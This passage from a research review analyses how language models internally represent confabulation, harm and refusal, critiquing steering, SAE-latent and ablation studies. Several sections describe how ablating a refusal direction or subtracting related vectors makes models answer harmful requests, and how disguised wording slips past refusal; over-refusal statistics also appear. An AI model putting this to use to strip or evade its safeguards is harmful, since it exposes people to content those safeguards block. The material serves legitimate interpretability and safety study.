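Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, report a direction that both detects confabulation and controls it. They wrote about 1,500 prompts in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal questions. Roughly half the prompts concern real entities and the rest concern invented ones, such as a disease called "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". They found the direction in Llama 3 8B as follows:

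1. Record the stream at layer 14 just before the first word of the reply.
2. Apply sparse principal component analysis, which finds a few directions along which the activations vary most, each using only some of the stream's coordinates.
3. Average the real and the invented prompts separately in this small space, subtract one average from the other, and convert the result back into a direction in the stream.

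Despite the word "sparse", this is a variant of the difference in means and not an SAE.

The direction transferred well between most topics. A classifier trained only on celebrities distinguished real from invented entities in the other seven categories with 95.8 per cent accuracy, but one trained on medical questions scored 51.2 per cent, about chance. The sparse step does not use the labels, so it can miss the difference between real and invented entities when something else varies more. This happened for most categories in Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention heads, where a classifier trained on the full activations transferred better.

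For the steering test, Ardoin and colleagues took the direction from the celebrity prompts and added multiples of it while Llama answered questions from every category. Multiples of one sign made Llama invent less about entities that don't exist, and moderate ones left most answers about real entities intact. Llama listed headaches and numbness as early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder without steering, but replied that there was no such disorder when steered. The sparse direction produced fewer incoherent replies than a plain difference in means for the same reduction in confabulation.

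The pushes were probably well outside the natural range. By the paper's formula, a multiple of 1 moves the residual stream by roughly the part of the average difference between real and invented entities that the sparse projection captures. The steering test applied multiples of up to 8 at every token of the reply, and the comparison of incoherent replies used multiples of 8 to 16.

A more basic problem is that the labels record whether an entity exists, while Llama's replies about invented entities vary. It correctly said that there was no evidence of a film called "Echoes of a Silent Moon", but described the function of an invented protein, "Chlorokinase", in detail. Both prompts have the same label, so the high accuracy shows that the direction detects unfamiliar entities, much as the entity latents do in Gemma. Ardoin and colleagues argue that the direction detects more than unfamiliarity.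 A classifier trained on questions about the last letter of a celebrity's name, which require no knowledge of the person, scored only 50.3 per cent on the other categories. This suggests that the signal depends on whether a question requires a fact about the entity, but the question requires that fact whether the model invents an answer or admits that it doesn't know.

They acknowledge that their direction might combine several factors, such as an unknown topic and a tendency to be creative. A better test would use only invented entities and compare Llama's confabulated replies with its "I don't know" replies.

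## How features for harm trigger refusal

The best-known result on safety refusals doesn't involve an SAE. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts in a range of open chat models. In each model, erasing this one direction from the residual stream disabled refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, describe the rough mechanism that this suggests:

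1. The early and middle layers work out from the prompt whether to refuse.
2. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across tokens.
3. Later layers read the direction and, if the signal is strong, produce the text of a refusal.

The 2024 result concerns the second step and doesn't explain how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction. It also leaves unclear what the direction represents. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse. A direction for either property would separate them.

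There may also be more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) credits Wollschläger and colleagues with showing that refusal has a cone of directions, any of which can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### Finding latents near the refusal direction

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they shortlisted the few latents whose directions were closest to the difference-in-means direction, ranked these by attribution patching, and kept the highest-ranked ones.

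Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every latent, which is impractical with tens of thousands of latents per layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (latent's value in the comparison run − its value in the original run) × gradient

A latent's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the latent's value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients for every latent. The output here is the probability of a word that begins a compliant answer minus the probability of "I", which begins most refusals. Suppose a latent has a value of 4 on a harmful prompt and 1 in the comparison run, and its gradient is −0.1. Changing its value from 4 to 1 would shift the output towards complying by an estimated (1 − 4) × (−0.1) = 0.3.

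This estimate assumes that the output changes at a steady rate. When a model is almost certain to refuse, a small change in any one latent may have no visible effect, so the gradient can be near zero even for a latent that matters. Yeo and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs.

Pushing the selected latents below zero, which never happens in normal running, made both models refuse less, as judged by a classifier that checked whether they had complied. Activating the latents on harmless requests made the models refuse more. Attribution patching did much worse without the shortlist. In Gemma, it selected latents for topics such as creativity and programming syntax, apparently because it uses only the first word of the reply.

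Suppressing the latents did not consistently cause smaller side effects than removing the plain direction. On replies to ordinary instructions, suppressing the latents raised Gemma's loss from 0.291 to 0.310, while removing the direction raised it to 0.337. In Llama, suppressing the latents raised the loss from 0.145 to 0.224, while removing the direction raised it only to 0.150.

### Separating harm latents from refusal latents

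A latent that affects refusal might represent a harmful topic or the refusal itself. To tell these apart, Yeo and colleagues repeated their search for such latents in each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were found in every category, and the rest in only some.

Suppressing the common latents reduced refusals much more than suppressing the specific ones, even within the specific latents' own category. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents alone had little effect. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the common latents represent refusal and the specific ones represent harmful concepts that trigger it.

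These names therefore depend on how widely the latents appear and how strongly they act, not on what they respond to. The automatic labels match the names only partly. Several refusal latents have labels about caution, approval or safety, but the Llama examples also include one labelled for violence and conflict and one for advertising. Some harm latents, such as those for legal terms and consequences, appeared in several of the seven categories but not all. Yeo and colleagues suggest that there may be intermediate steps, in which harm leads to concepts of legality, then of consequences, and then to refusal.

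If harm latents trigger refusal latents, suppressing the first group should weaken the second. Yeo and colleagues measured this at the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's message, where the refusal latents are most active:

suppression = (refusal latents' activation before − activation after) ÷ activation before

As a control, they suppressed random sets 100 times larger than the set of harm latents.

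| Effect | Model | Harm latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal latents | Gemma | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Suppression of refusal latents | Llama | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Gemma | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Llama | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm latents clearly have a larger effect than the random latents, but this control is weaker than its size suggests because most random latents are inactive, as in Vicentino's comparison. If one latent in 500 is active on a given token, a random set of 1,000 has only about two active latents on that token.

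The effect may also be partly geometric. Because of the shortlist, the harm latents point almost as much along the refusal direction as the refusal latents do, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 respectively. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.19 with the refusal direction, pushing the stream back 10 units along it also moves the stream back 1.9 units along the refusal direction. The activation of a refusal latent that reads the refusal direction would then tend to fall even if the model never computes refusal from harm. Random latents that are equally active and equally close to the refusal direction would make a better control.

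### What the search took for granted

The search uses the simpler method's direction in three ways. The direction determines the shortlist. For the comparison run, Yeo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt with the direction removed instead of finding a harmless prompt of the same length. The first word of that run serves as the compliant word in the score.

The search therefore can't independently confirm that the direction matters. It is also likely to miss harm latents. An early latent for fraud need not point along the refusal direction, since later layers could compute that direction from the latent. Yeo and colleagues shortlisted latents at every layer partly to catch such cases, but they acknowledge that the method depends on how good the refusal direction is. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, also starts its search for latents from that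 direction.

Another limitation is that the SAEs were trained on the base models. In Gemma, their reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the SAEs further on chat data raised this to 0.98.

Yeo and colleagues also selected latents on the same prompts they used for evaluation. For the main comparison, they chose a separate set of latents for every prompt. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one refusal, but it doesn't show that the same latents would control refusals on new prompts. Choosing latents for each prompt also gives the SAE method more freedom than the difference in means, which uses one direction for a whole dataset.

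The division into common and specific latents has a similar problem. A latent had to appear in all seven categories to count as common, so no category was left for testing. Finding the common latents in six categories and testing them on the seventh would be more convincing. There is some evidence that they generalise, since more than 60 per cent of the refusal latents reappeared when the researchers ran the search on a different dataset.

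### Requests that look harmless

That dataset contains harmful requests worded to look innocent. Both models complied with about 70 per cent of them. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the requests to make the harm obvious, and kept the pairs in which the model answered the disguised version but refused the rewritten one. They compared the latents' activations between the two versions, and made the same comparison for disguised requests that the model had refused.

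| Model and outcome for the disguised request | Fall in refusal latents | Fall in harm latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, refused | 10% | 5% |

This comparison involves no steering, so all the activations are ordinary. In Llama, the disguise weakened the refusal latents but left the harm latents mostly intact, as one would expect if the two are separate. In Gemma, both groups weakened. The researchers suggest that the disguise hides the particular words that the harm latents respond to. These pairs are a minority, however, because the models answered most of the requests even without the disguise, refusing only 38 and 42 per cent.

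Yeo and colleagues then tested whether the refusal latents make a better classifier than the full residual stream. They trained a linear probe on each to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. The test set contained openly harmful requests and disguised ones that the model had answered. In Gemma, the probe on the latents scored 0.86, compared with 0.68 for the probe on the residual stream. In Llama, the scores were 0.75 and 0.51.

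Yeo and colleagues counted the disguised requests as harmless because the model had complied with them, so they marked a probe wrong when it correctly recognised one as harmful. These scores therefore don't measure how well the probes detect harm. The last column below shows what the averages would be if the disguised requests counted as harmful.

| Model | Probe | Openly harmful | Disguised | Reported average | Average with disguised requests as harmful |
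|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma | Refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Llama | Dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama | Refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Llama's dense probe flagged 97 per cent of the disguised requests as harmful. Those flags counted as errors, so its accuracy was only 3 per cent, but it detected harm far better than the latents did.

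The comparison is also unfair as a test of predicting refusal. The model refuses most of the harmful requests in the training data, so training doesn't determine whether the dense probe learns to detect harm or refusal. The latents had an advantage because the researchers had already selected them for their effect on refusal. A fairer comparison would use a dense probe trained on which requests the model refused, or the residual stream's component along the refusal direction. The experiment does support the claim that the refusal latents track the model's behaviour more than the harm in the request. The results from Llama's dense probe also suggest that information about harm is still present when Llama complies.

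### Latents in earlier layers

Lee, Breck and Arditi addressed the first step of the mechanism more directly in a short study of Gemma 2 2B's chat version. They measured the stream's component along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, in a middle layer. They then computed how changes to the stream in an early layer would affect that component:

score of a latent = sum over prompt tokens of (gradient of the refusal component · latent's direction)

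A latent scores highly if adding its direction early on would increase the refusal component later. It can do so without pointing along the refusal direction, so this method can find harm latents that Yeo and colleagues' shortlist would exclude.

The researchers wrote three harmless requests that they expected to be near the border between refusal and compliance. Gemma answered all three. They then added one of the high-scoring latents at the prompt's tokens, usually at that latent's highest recorded activation.

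| Request | Latent added | Grounds for refusal in the steered reply |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| A laboratory test of a new bacterium | Infectious disease | A potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | Scamming people is illegal |

Steering with the refusal direction also produced refusals, but their content differed from that of the refusals produced by steering with the latents. In the payment example, Gemma said that asking for money in exchange for a service is legitimate, but warned against manipulating or pressuring people into paying. For the hugging request, latents for social gestures, farewells and greetings had the most negative scores, which suggests that innocent readings of a request make refusal less likely.

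The matching explanations are weaker evidence than the change in the refusal component, because adding a latent for scams would probably make a reply mention scams whether or not that latent had caused the refusal. Random latents changed that component less. The harm latents had their largest effect at about their maximum activations, so the result doesn't depend on the extreme values used for the entity latents. However, applying a latent's maximum activation at every token of a prompt is still unusual.

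The three requests were written by hand, and the researchers say their choice of early layer was arbitrary. They found the latents using requests that Gemma answered, so these latents could trigger a refusal but may not be the ones that do so on a harmful prompt. The researchers expected the gradient to be less informative on harmful prompts, because the refusal component may already be near its maximum.

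### A general feature that fine-tuning assembles

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, though it would advertise either product separately, so the refusal depended on the combination.

To look beyond single prompts, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature typically influences every other one. One group of features responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, mostly in ordinary text. These features activate a second group that represents harmful requests in general. The second group fires mainly when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate, and it activates refusal features in later layers. Several dozen features were consistently influential across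 200 varied harmful prompts. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so refusal in Haiku is probably more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. They support this by reporting that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This is limited evidence about when the model learned to refuse. Pretraining text contains few examples of assistants refusing requests, so a dictionary trained on it is unlikely to include a refusal feature even if the model has one.

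Base models can refuse to some extent, so fine-tuning doesn't create the ability from nothing. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that refusal directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could both produce and prevent refusals in the base versions.

Fine-tuning may build most of the refusal mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies OLMo-3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, also releases versions from different stages of training. The paper compares the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model with the chat model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, about twice the upper end of the range expected by chance (0.070), so the base model contains a weak precursor. Across 13 versions from late in pretraining, the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. By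 contrast, directions for moral content kept a similarity of about 0.76 to their pretrained form after fine-tuning.

The two results are compatible because a direction from a chat model can control a base model that hardly uses it. Similarly, three quite different directions could all make Qwen3-1.7B begin a refusal.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs

The strongest independent evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They focused on harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, and compared the activations at two tokens in these requests with those in ordinary cases.

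| Token | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's request | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles harmless requests |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Resembles answered requests | Resembles refused requests |

The residual stream therefore seems to reflect harm at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later, after the chat format's closing tokens. This fits the location of the refusal latents in the SAE work.

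Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these tokens and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse it. To separate the two effects, they also asked the models whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

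The first result is convincing because a direction that merely promoted refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second is less convincing because "No" is a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction might have kept the answer at "No" even if it had also changed the model's judgement.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two further findings that match the SAE results. Harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent, much like the specific and common latents. A detector based on the harmfulness signal also recognised 75 per cent of a set of persuasive harmful requests that Qwen2 had not refused, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content.

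Information about harm also appears at positions other than the end of the request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a linear classifier at the last token of the prompt to distinguish ten categories of harm, with an average AUROC of 0.937. The score was already 0.903 at the first layer, so much of it may come from the vocabulary of the requests.

Other studies measure the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) found that the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that the general pattern recurs in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in a multilingual model's residual stream accompanying refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10.

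Such angles can mislead because they depend on the prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew a claim that refusal responds to something separate from harm, after testing harm and alarming wording independently showed that harm mattered more. The correction is consistent with a chain from harm to refusal, but it shows that a small cosine is poor evidence about what causes a refusal.

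Reblitz-Richardson tested what causes refusal in OLMo-3 by swapping activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, which avoids artificially large changes to the activations. As he copied more of the directions for moral content from one request to the other, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three quarters of the input that determined refusal lay outside the moral directions, so harm was a cause of refusal in OLMo-3 but far from the only one. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content.

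## What different kinds of refusal share

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need an ability they lack, or that only sound harmful. If all these refusals used the same mechanism, evidence about safety refusals would also apply to knowledge refusals. Joad and colleagues tested this idea in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, posted in February 2026. They compared eleven sets of prompts in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

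### Eleven directions

Six of the sets contain requests that break content policies, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four others contain requests that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, or need an ability the model lacks, such as drawing. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). It pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar, such as asking how to annihilate bed bugs. None of the sets consists of questions about unfamiliar names, so the results apply to knowledge refusal only by analogy.

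For each set, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from about 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They read the residual stream at the second-to-last token of the prompt. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two sets' directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a median of 0.57. Directions from repeated samples of the same set have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between sets.

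The directions form two clusters, one containing the seven safety directions (including the XSTest one) and the other containing the remaining four. The average cosine similarity is 0.71 within the safety cluster, 0.64 within the other cluster, and 0.42 between the two.

The XSTest direction is a safety direction because it comes from the benchmark's unsafe requests, even though XSTest was designed to measure over-refusal. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Its average cosine with the direction for harmful requests was only about 0.10. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a larger overlap of 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their over-refusal direction varied with the task, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment.

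### The same trade-off in different styles

Joad and colleagues tested each direction by steering with it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusals to only 65 per cent for harmful requests and 70 per cent for harmless ones, and left Qwen's at about half.

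The Gemma result says little about the directions by itself, because any push strong enough to make a model refuse everything gives the same scores. Weaker pushes are more informative:

| Direction in Gemma | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
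| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Missing ability | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The safety directions have a larger effect than the others at the same strength. But when two directions cause similar rates of over-refusal, they also cause similar rates of refusal on harmful requests. The directions therefore act as if they all change the same tendency to refuse, by different amounts at a given strength. Oddly, at strength 10, Gemma refused only 20 to 29 per cent of the harmless requests, well below the 50 per cent reported without steering, so the runs with weaker steering may have had a different baseline.

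The directions differ more in the style of refusal they produce. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for treating the model as a person made the model reply that it was not a person and could not act in the real world. The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand. The direction for unqualified advice made it discuss illegality and add that it was not a lawyer.

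A language model sorted 25 steered replies per direction by the reason each gave. In Gemma, the direction for treating the model as a person always produced replies about the model's limitations, and the direction for incomplete requests produced complaints about unclear wording in 76 per cent of replies. The reasons matched the directions less consistently in the other models. In Llama, for example, the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety reasons.

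To separate style from subject matter, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts to keep their topics but invite a different kind of refusal. Steering Gemma with a direction computed from rewritten safety prompts raised the number of refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from the other five rewrites added at most 7 replies in the intended style, and two of them slightly reduced the number. The comparison was with unsteered replies, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewriting the prompts from that of steering.

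### Shared and private latents

Joad and colleagues explain the common trade-off by a core of latents that all the sets share, plus a tail of latents tied to particular styles or subjects. Suppose there are three latents with perpendicular directions:

- shared refusal: (1, 0, 0)
- unclear request: (0, 1, 0)
- illegality: (0, 0, 1)

Suppose a model's activation consists of three numbers. The model refuses whenever the first exceeds 3, and the other two determine the reason it states. The direction for incomplete requests might be (1, 1, 0) and the one for safety (1, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.5. Adding three times either direction to a harmless request at (1, 0, 0) gives (4, 3, 0) or (4, 0, 3), so the model refuses in both cases but gives different reasons.

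To look for a core shared by different kinds of refusal in Gemma, the researchers ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. They did this for each of the eleven sets of refused prompts at three layers and kept the top 1,000 latents each time. At each layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared in all eleven lists, and roughly 300 others appeared in only some.

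This overlap may exaggerate the shared core because the lists are so long. In the SAEs that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* used for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, only 42 to 77 latents are active on a typical token. If fewer than 1,000 latents fire more often on refused prompts, latents with tied scores must fill the rest of each list. A fixed rule for breaking ties would then put many of the same irrelevant latents in every list.

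The steering results are better evidence that the top latents matter. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of only ten top latents for each set and steered with the average. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 71 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and 65 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. Random latents had much weaker effects that did not grow steadily with strength.

The researchers also checked whether the latents could account for the original directions. For each prompt, they multiplied the direction of each top refusal latent by its activation and added the results. The average cosine similarity between this sum and the set's difference-in-means direction ranged from about 0.85 to 0.97.

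If the reconstructions are this accurate, the shared latents can't contribute in the same proportions to every set. The directions for incomplete requests and XSTest are about 94 degrees apart, and their reconstructions are typically within about 32 and 14 degrees of them, respectively, so the two reconstructions must be at least about 48 degrees apart. Much of the difference between kinds of refusal may therefore come from how strongly the shared latents fire, as well as from which private latents fire with them.

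Some shared latents may also have different meanings in different sets. GPT-4 labelled latent 7137 as responding to requests for malware and personal information in the crime set, but to requests to translate or transcribe attached media in the missing-ability set. It wrote each label from the 20 prompts in that set that activated the latent most, then revised the labels after grouping the latents into categories. A label can therefore reflect the prompts GPT-4 saw more than the latent's general function. A latent that responds to both kinds of request might represent something broader, such as being asked to produce a document.

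Different refusal directions could also have the same effect without sharing latents, if later layers process them in the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three refusal vectors, one computed from a difference in means and two trained. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. It then identified the connections in later layers that carried each vector's effect. These circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. All three vectors concerned safety refusal and acted at the same layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether other kinds of refusal use the same circuit.

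### Removing the safety direction

Removing a direction is a better test of what a model's refusals depend on than steering, which shows what can make it refuse. Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety prompts and tested Gemma on 47 requests from each set, all of which it had previously refused. Gemma then refused none of the requests about crimes or hate speech, but still refused 34 to 45 per cent of those in the four non-safety sets. On those four sets, Llama refused 11 to 49 per cent and Qwen 15 to 47 per cent, although the researchers had chosen the requests because Gemma refused them.

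They conclude that the non-safety refusals involve additional directions. But Gemma refused all of the non-safety requests before the safety direction was removed and fewer than half of them afterward, which is evidence that safety and non-safety refusals partly depend on the same direction.

The toy example shows how this can happen. Removing the safety direction from an illegal request at (5, 0, 5) leaves nothing, so the model answers. For an unclear request at (5, 5, 0), removing it reduces the shared component from 5 to 2.5, and the model also answers. For an even less clear request at (7, 7, 0), the shared component falls only to 3.5, so the model still refuses.

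A second test gives a different estimate of how much the kinds of refusal share. It used a direction computed from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts. The table shows the percentage of refusals that disappeared when this direction was ablated.

| Model | Safety sets | Non-safety sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
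| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |

Gemma's safety and non-safety refusals look much more separate in this test than in the first, while Qwen's appear to share most of their internal mechanisms. The Llama figures are less reliable because Llama was tested on prompts that a Qwen model had refused.

The result also depends heavily on which prompts define the direction. The WildGuardMix direction in the main set of eleven removed only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while the direction in the table removed 75.8 per cent overall. Both came from 64 prompts in the same collection, and repeated samples from that collection had given nearly identical directions, so sampling noise seems unlikely to explain the gap. A single ablation result is therefore weak evidence of how much of their mechanism two kinds of refusal share.

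### Testing the overlap with matched prompts

The eleven directions may be similar partly because of how they were computed. The researchers took harmless prompts for ten of the sets from the same pool, and subtracting a common average makes directions more alike. Suppose the average activations for two unrelated sets and the harmless pool form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the pool to the two sets are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore have a cosine near the observed median even if they have nothing in common.

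XSTest supplied its own harmless prompts. Its direction has an average cosine of 0.12 with the four non-safety directions, while the other six safety directions average 0.47 with them. This fits the concern about the shared pool, although XSTest also differs in other ways.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. A group might contain a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and an answerable near-copy of each. Across three models and their fine-tuned versions, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, an overlap that a shared pool of harmless prompts can't explain.

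The choice of topics might explain what the two kinds of refusal share, because both kinds of prompt concern sensitive subjects such as private data, fraud and malware. A question about a fictional person's phone number could trigger a safety refusal as well as a knowledge refusal. A question about a fictional basketball player's birthplace would be a cleaner comparison because the topic isn't sensitive.

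Classifiers also transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round. Those trained to tell safety refusals from their controls were 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge classifiers may have learned to detect invented names, which the safety prompts lack.

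Son and colleagues propose that a model's earlier layers determine whether it refuses and its last layers specify the reason. In those last layers, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal". This agrees with the changes in style that Joad and colleagues found. But the last layers mostly encode the next word, so differences in wording should appear there even if earlier layers already distinguished the reasons. Joad and colleagues read their main directions at one token near the end of the prompt, so they could also have missed differences at the tokens of the request itself.

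*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of prompts with the same template, such as one asking who wrote a real novel and one asking who wrote an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, steering with directions from these pairs affected refusals more than steering with directions from separately collected prompts. Steering with a direction for one kind of refusal (ambiguity, missing knowledge or safety) also affected the other two.

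In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed a direction solely from harmless questions, some answerable and some not. When they subtracted it, three models answered 72 to 100 per cent of harmful requests. They then removed the part of this direction that lay along the safety-refusal direction, which weakened the effect in two of the models but did not eliminate it in any. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour. In Llama and Qwen, the subtracted vector was 65 per cent as long as a typical residual stream vector, so ordinary values along the direction may not have the same effect.

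### Backup latents

Redundancy could explain why adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, while removing any one of them eliminated at most 14 per cent of its refusals. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in several models.

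*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes a search, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for groups of latents whose ablation stopped a refusal. Many latents in these groups were inactive on the original prompt, but leaving them out of the ablation often restored the refusal. The researchers concluded that these latents stay dormant until the ablation suppresses earlier ones. Ablating equally many random active latents almost never stopped a refusal, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effect.

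It is less clear that the dormant latents are backups for detecting harm. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on tokens of the chat format, nearly always on the marker that opens every text. The model processes this marker before the request, so the activations there can't depend on what the request says. These latents may be reacting to the ablation itself. Many of their labels concern punctuation or programming. Three people also judged which categories of harm each of Llama's refusal latents represented, and their answers matched the categories that activated the latent only 13 per cent of the time.

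Redundancy can hide a latent's effect, and it can also make a dormant backup look like part of the cause. Suppose latent A causes a refusal, and latent B becomes active and causes a refusal only when A is suppressed. Researchers must then remove both to make the model answer, although B was inactive during the original refusal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the same general point, that compensation can lead researchers to underestimate a component's importance and misidentify its role. To explain the original refusal, researchers therefore need to record which latents were active before the ablation and which ones they had to remove.

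## Whether simpler methods would have found the same mechanisms

Explaining why a model refuses or confabulates involves finding a relevant signal in the model, classifying inputs with it, controlling behaviour with it, and breaking the mechanism behind it into parts. An SAE could be worth training for one of these tasks even if simpler methods do the others equally well.

### Noticing the signal and classifying with it

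Many simple measurements reveal whether a model recognises a name. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. They then tried six ways of separating the two sets.

| Signal | Where they read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
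| Linear probe | Layer 5 onwards | AUROC 1.000 |
| Output of one attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Entropy of the top five next tokens | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One SAE latent | Layer 22 | Fires on 88% of invented and 0% of real entities |
| One MLP neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| Length of the name's embedding | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

If the two sets are the same size, a latent that fires on 88 per cent of one and none of the other classifies 94 per cent of the questions correctly. The latent therefore scored higher than the neuron and the embedding, but not the probe or the attention head. In Vicentino's comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, a probe and a difference-in-means direction also scored slightly higher than the best latent. Entropy and embedding length require no labelled examples, whereas picking one latent out of thousands requires knowing which names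 are invented.

The embedding result also suggests that the task was easy. A token's residual stream starts from its embedding, so the embedding's length can only reflect which tokens the name contains. "Norlandia" probably looks invented from its tokens alone, but "Wilson Brown" would not. Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones (AUROC 0.993). But obscure names, like invented ones, may contain rarer tokens.

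### Neurons instead of latents

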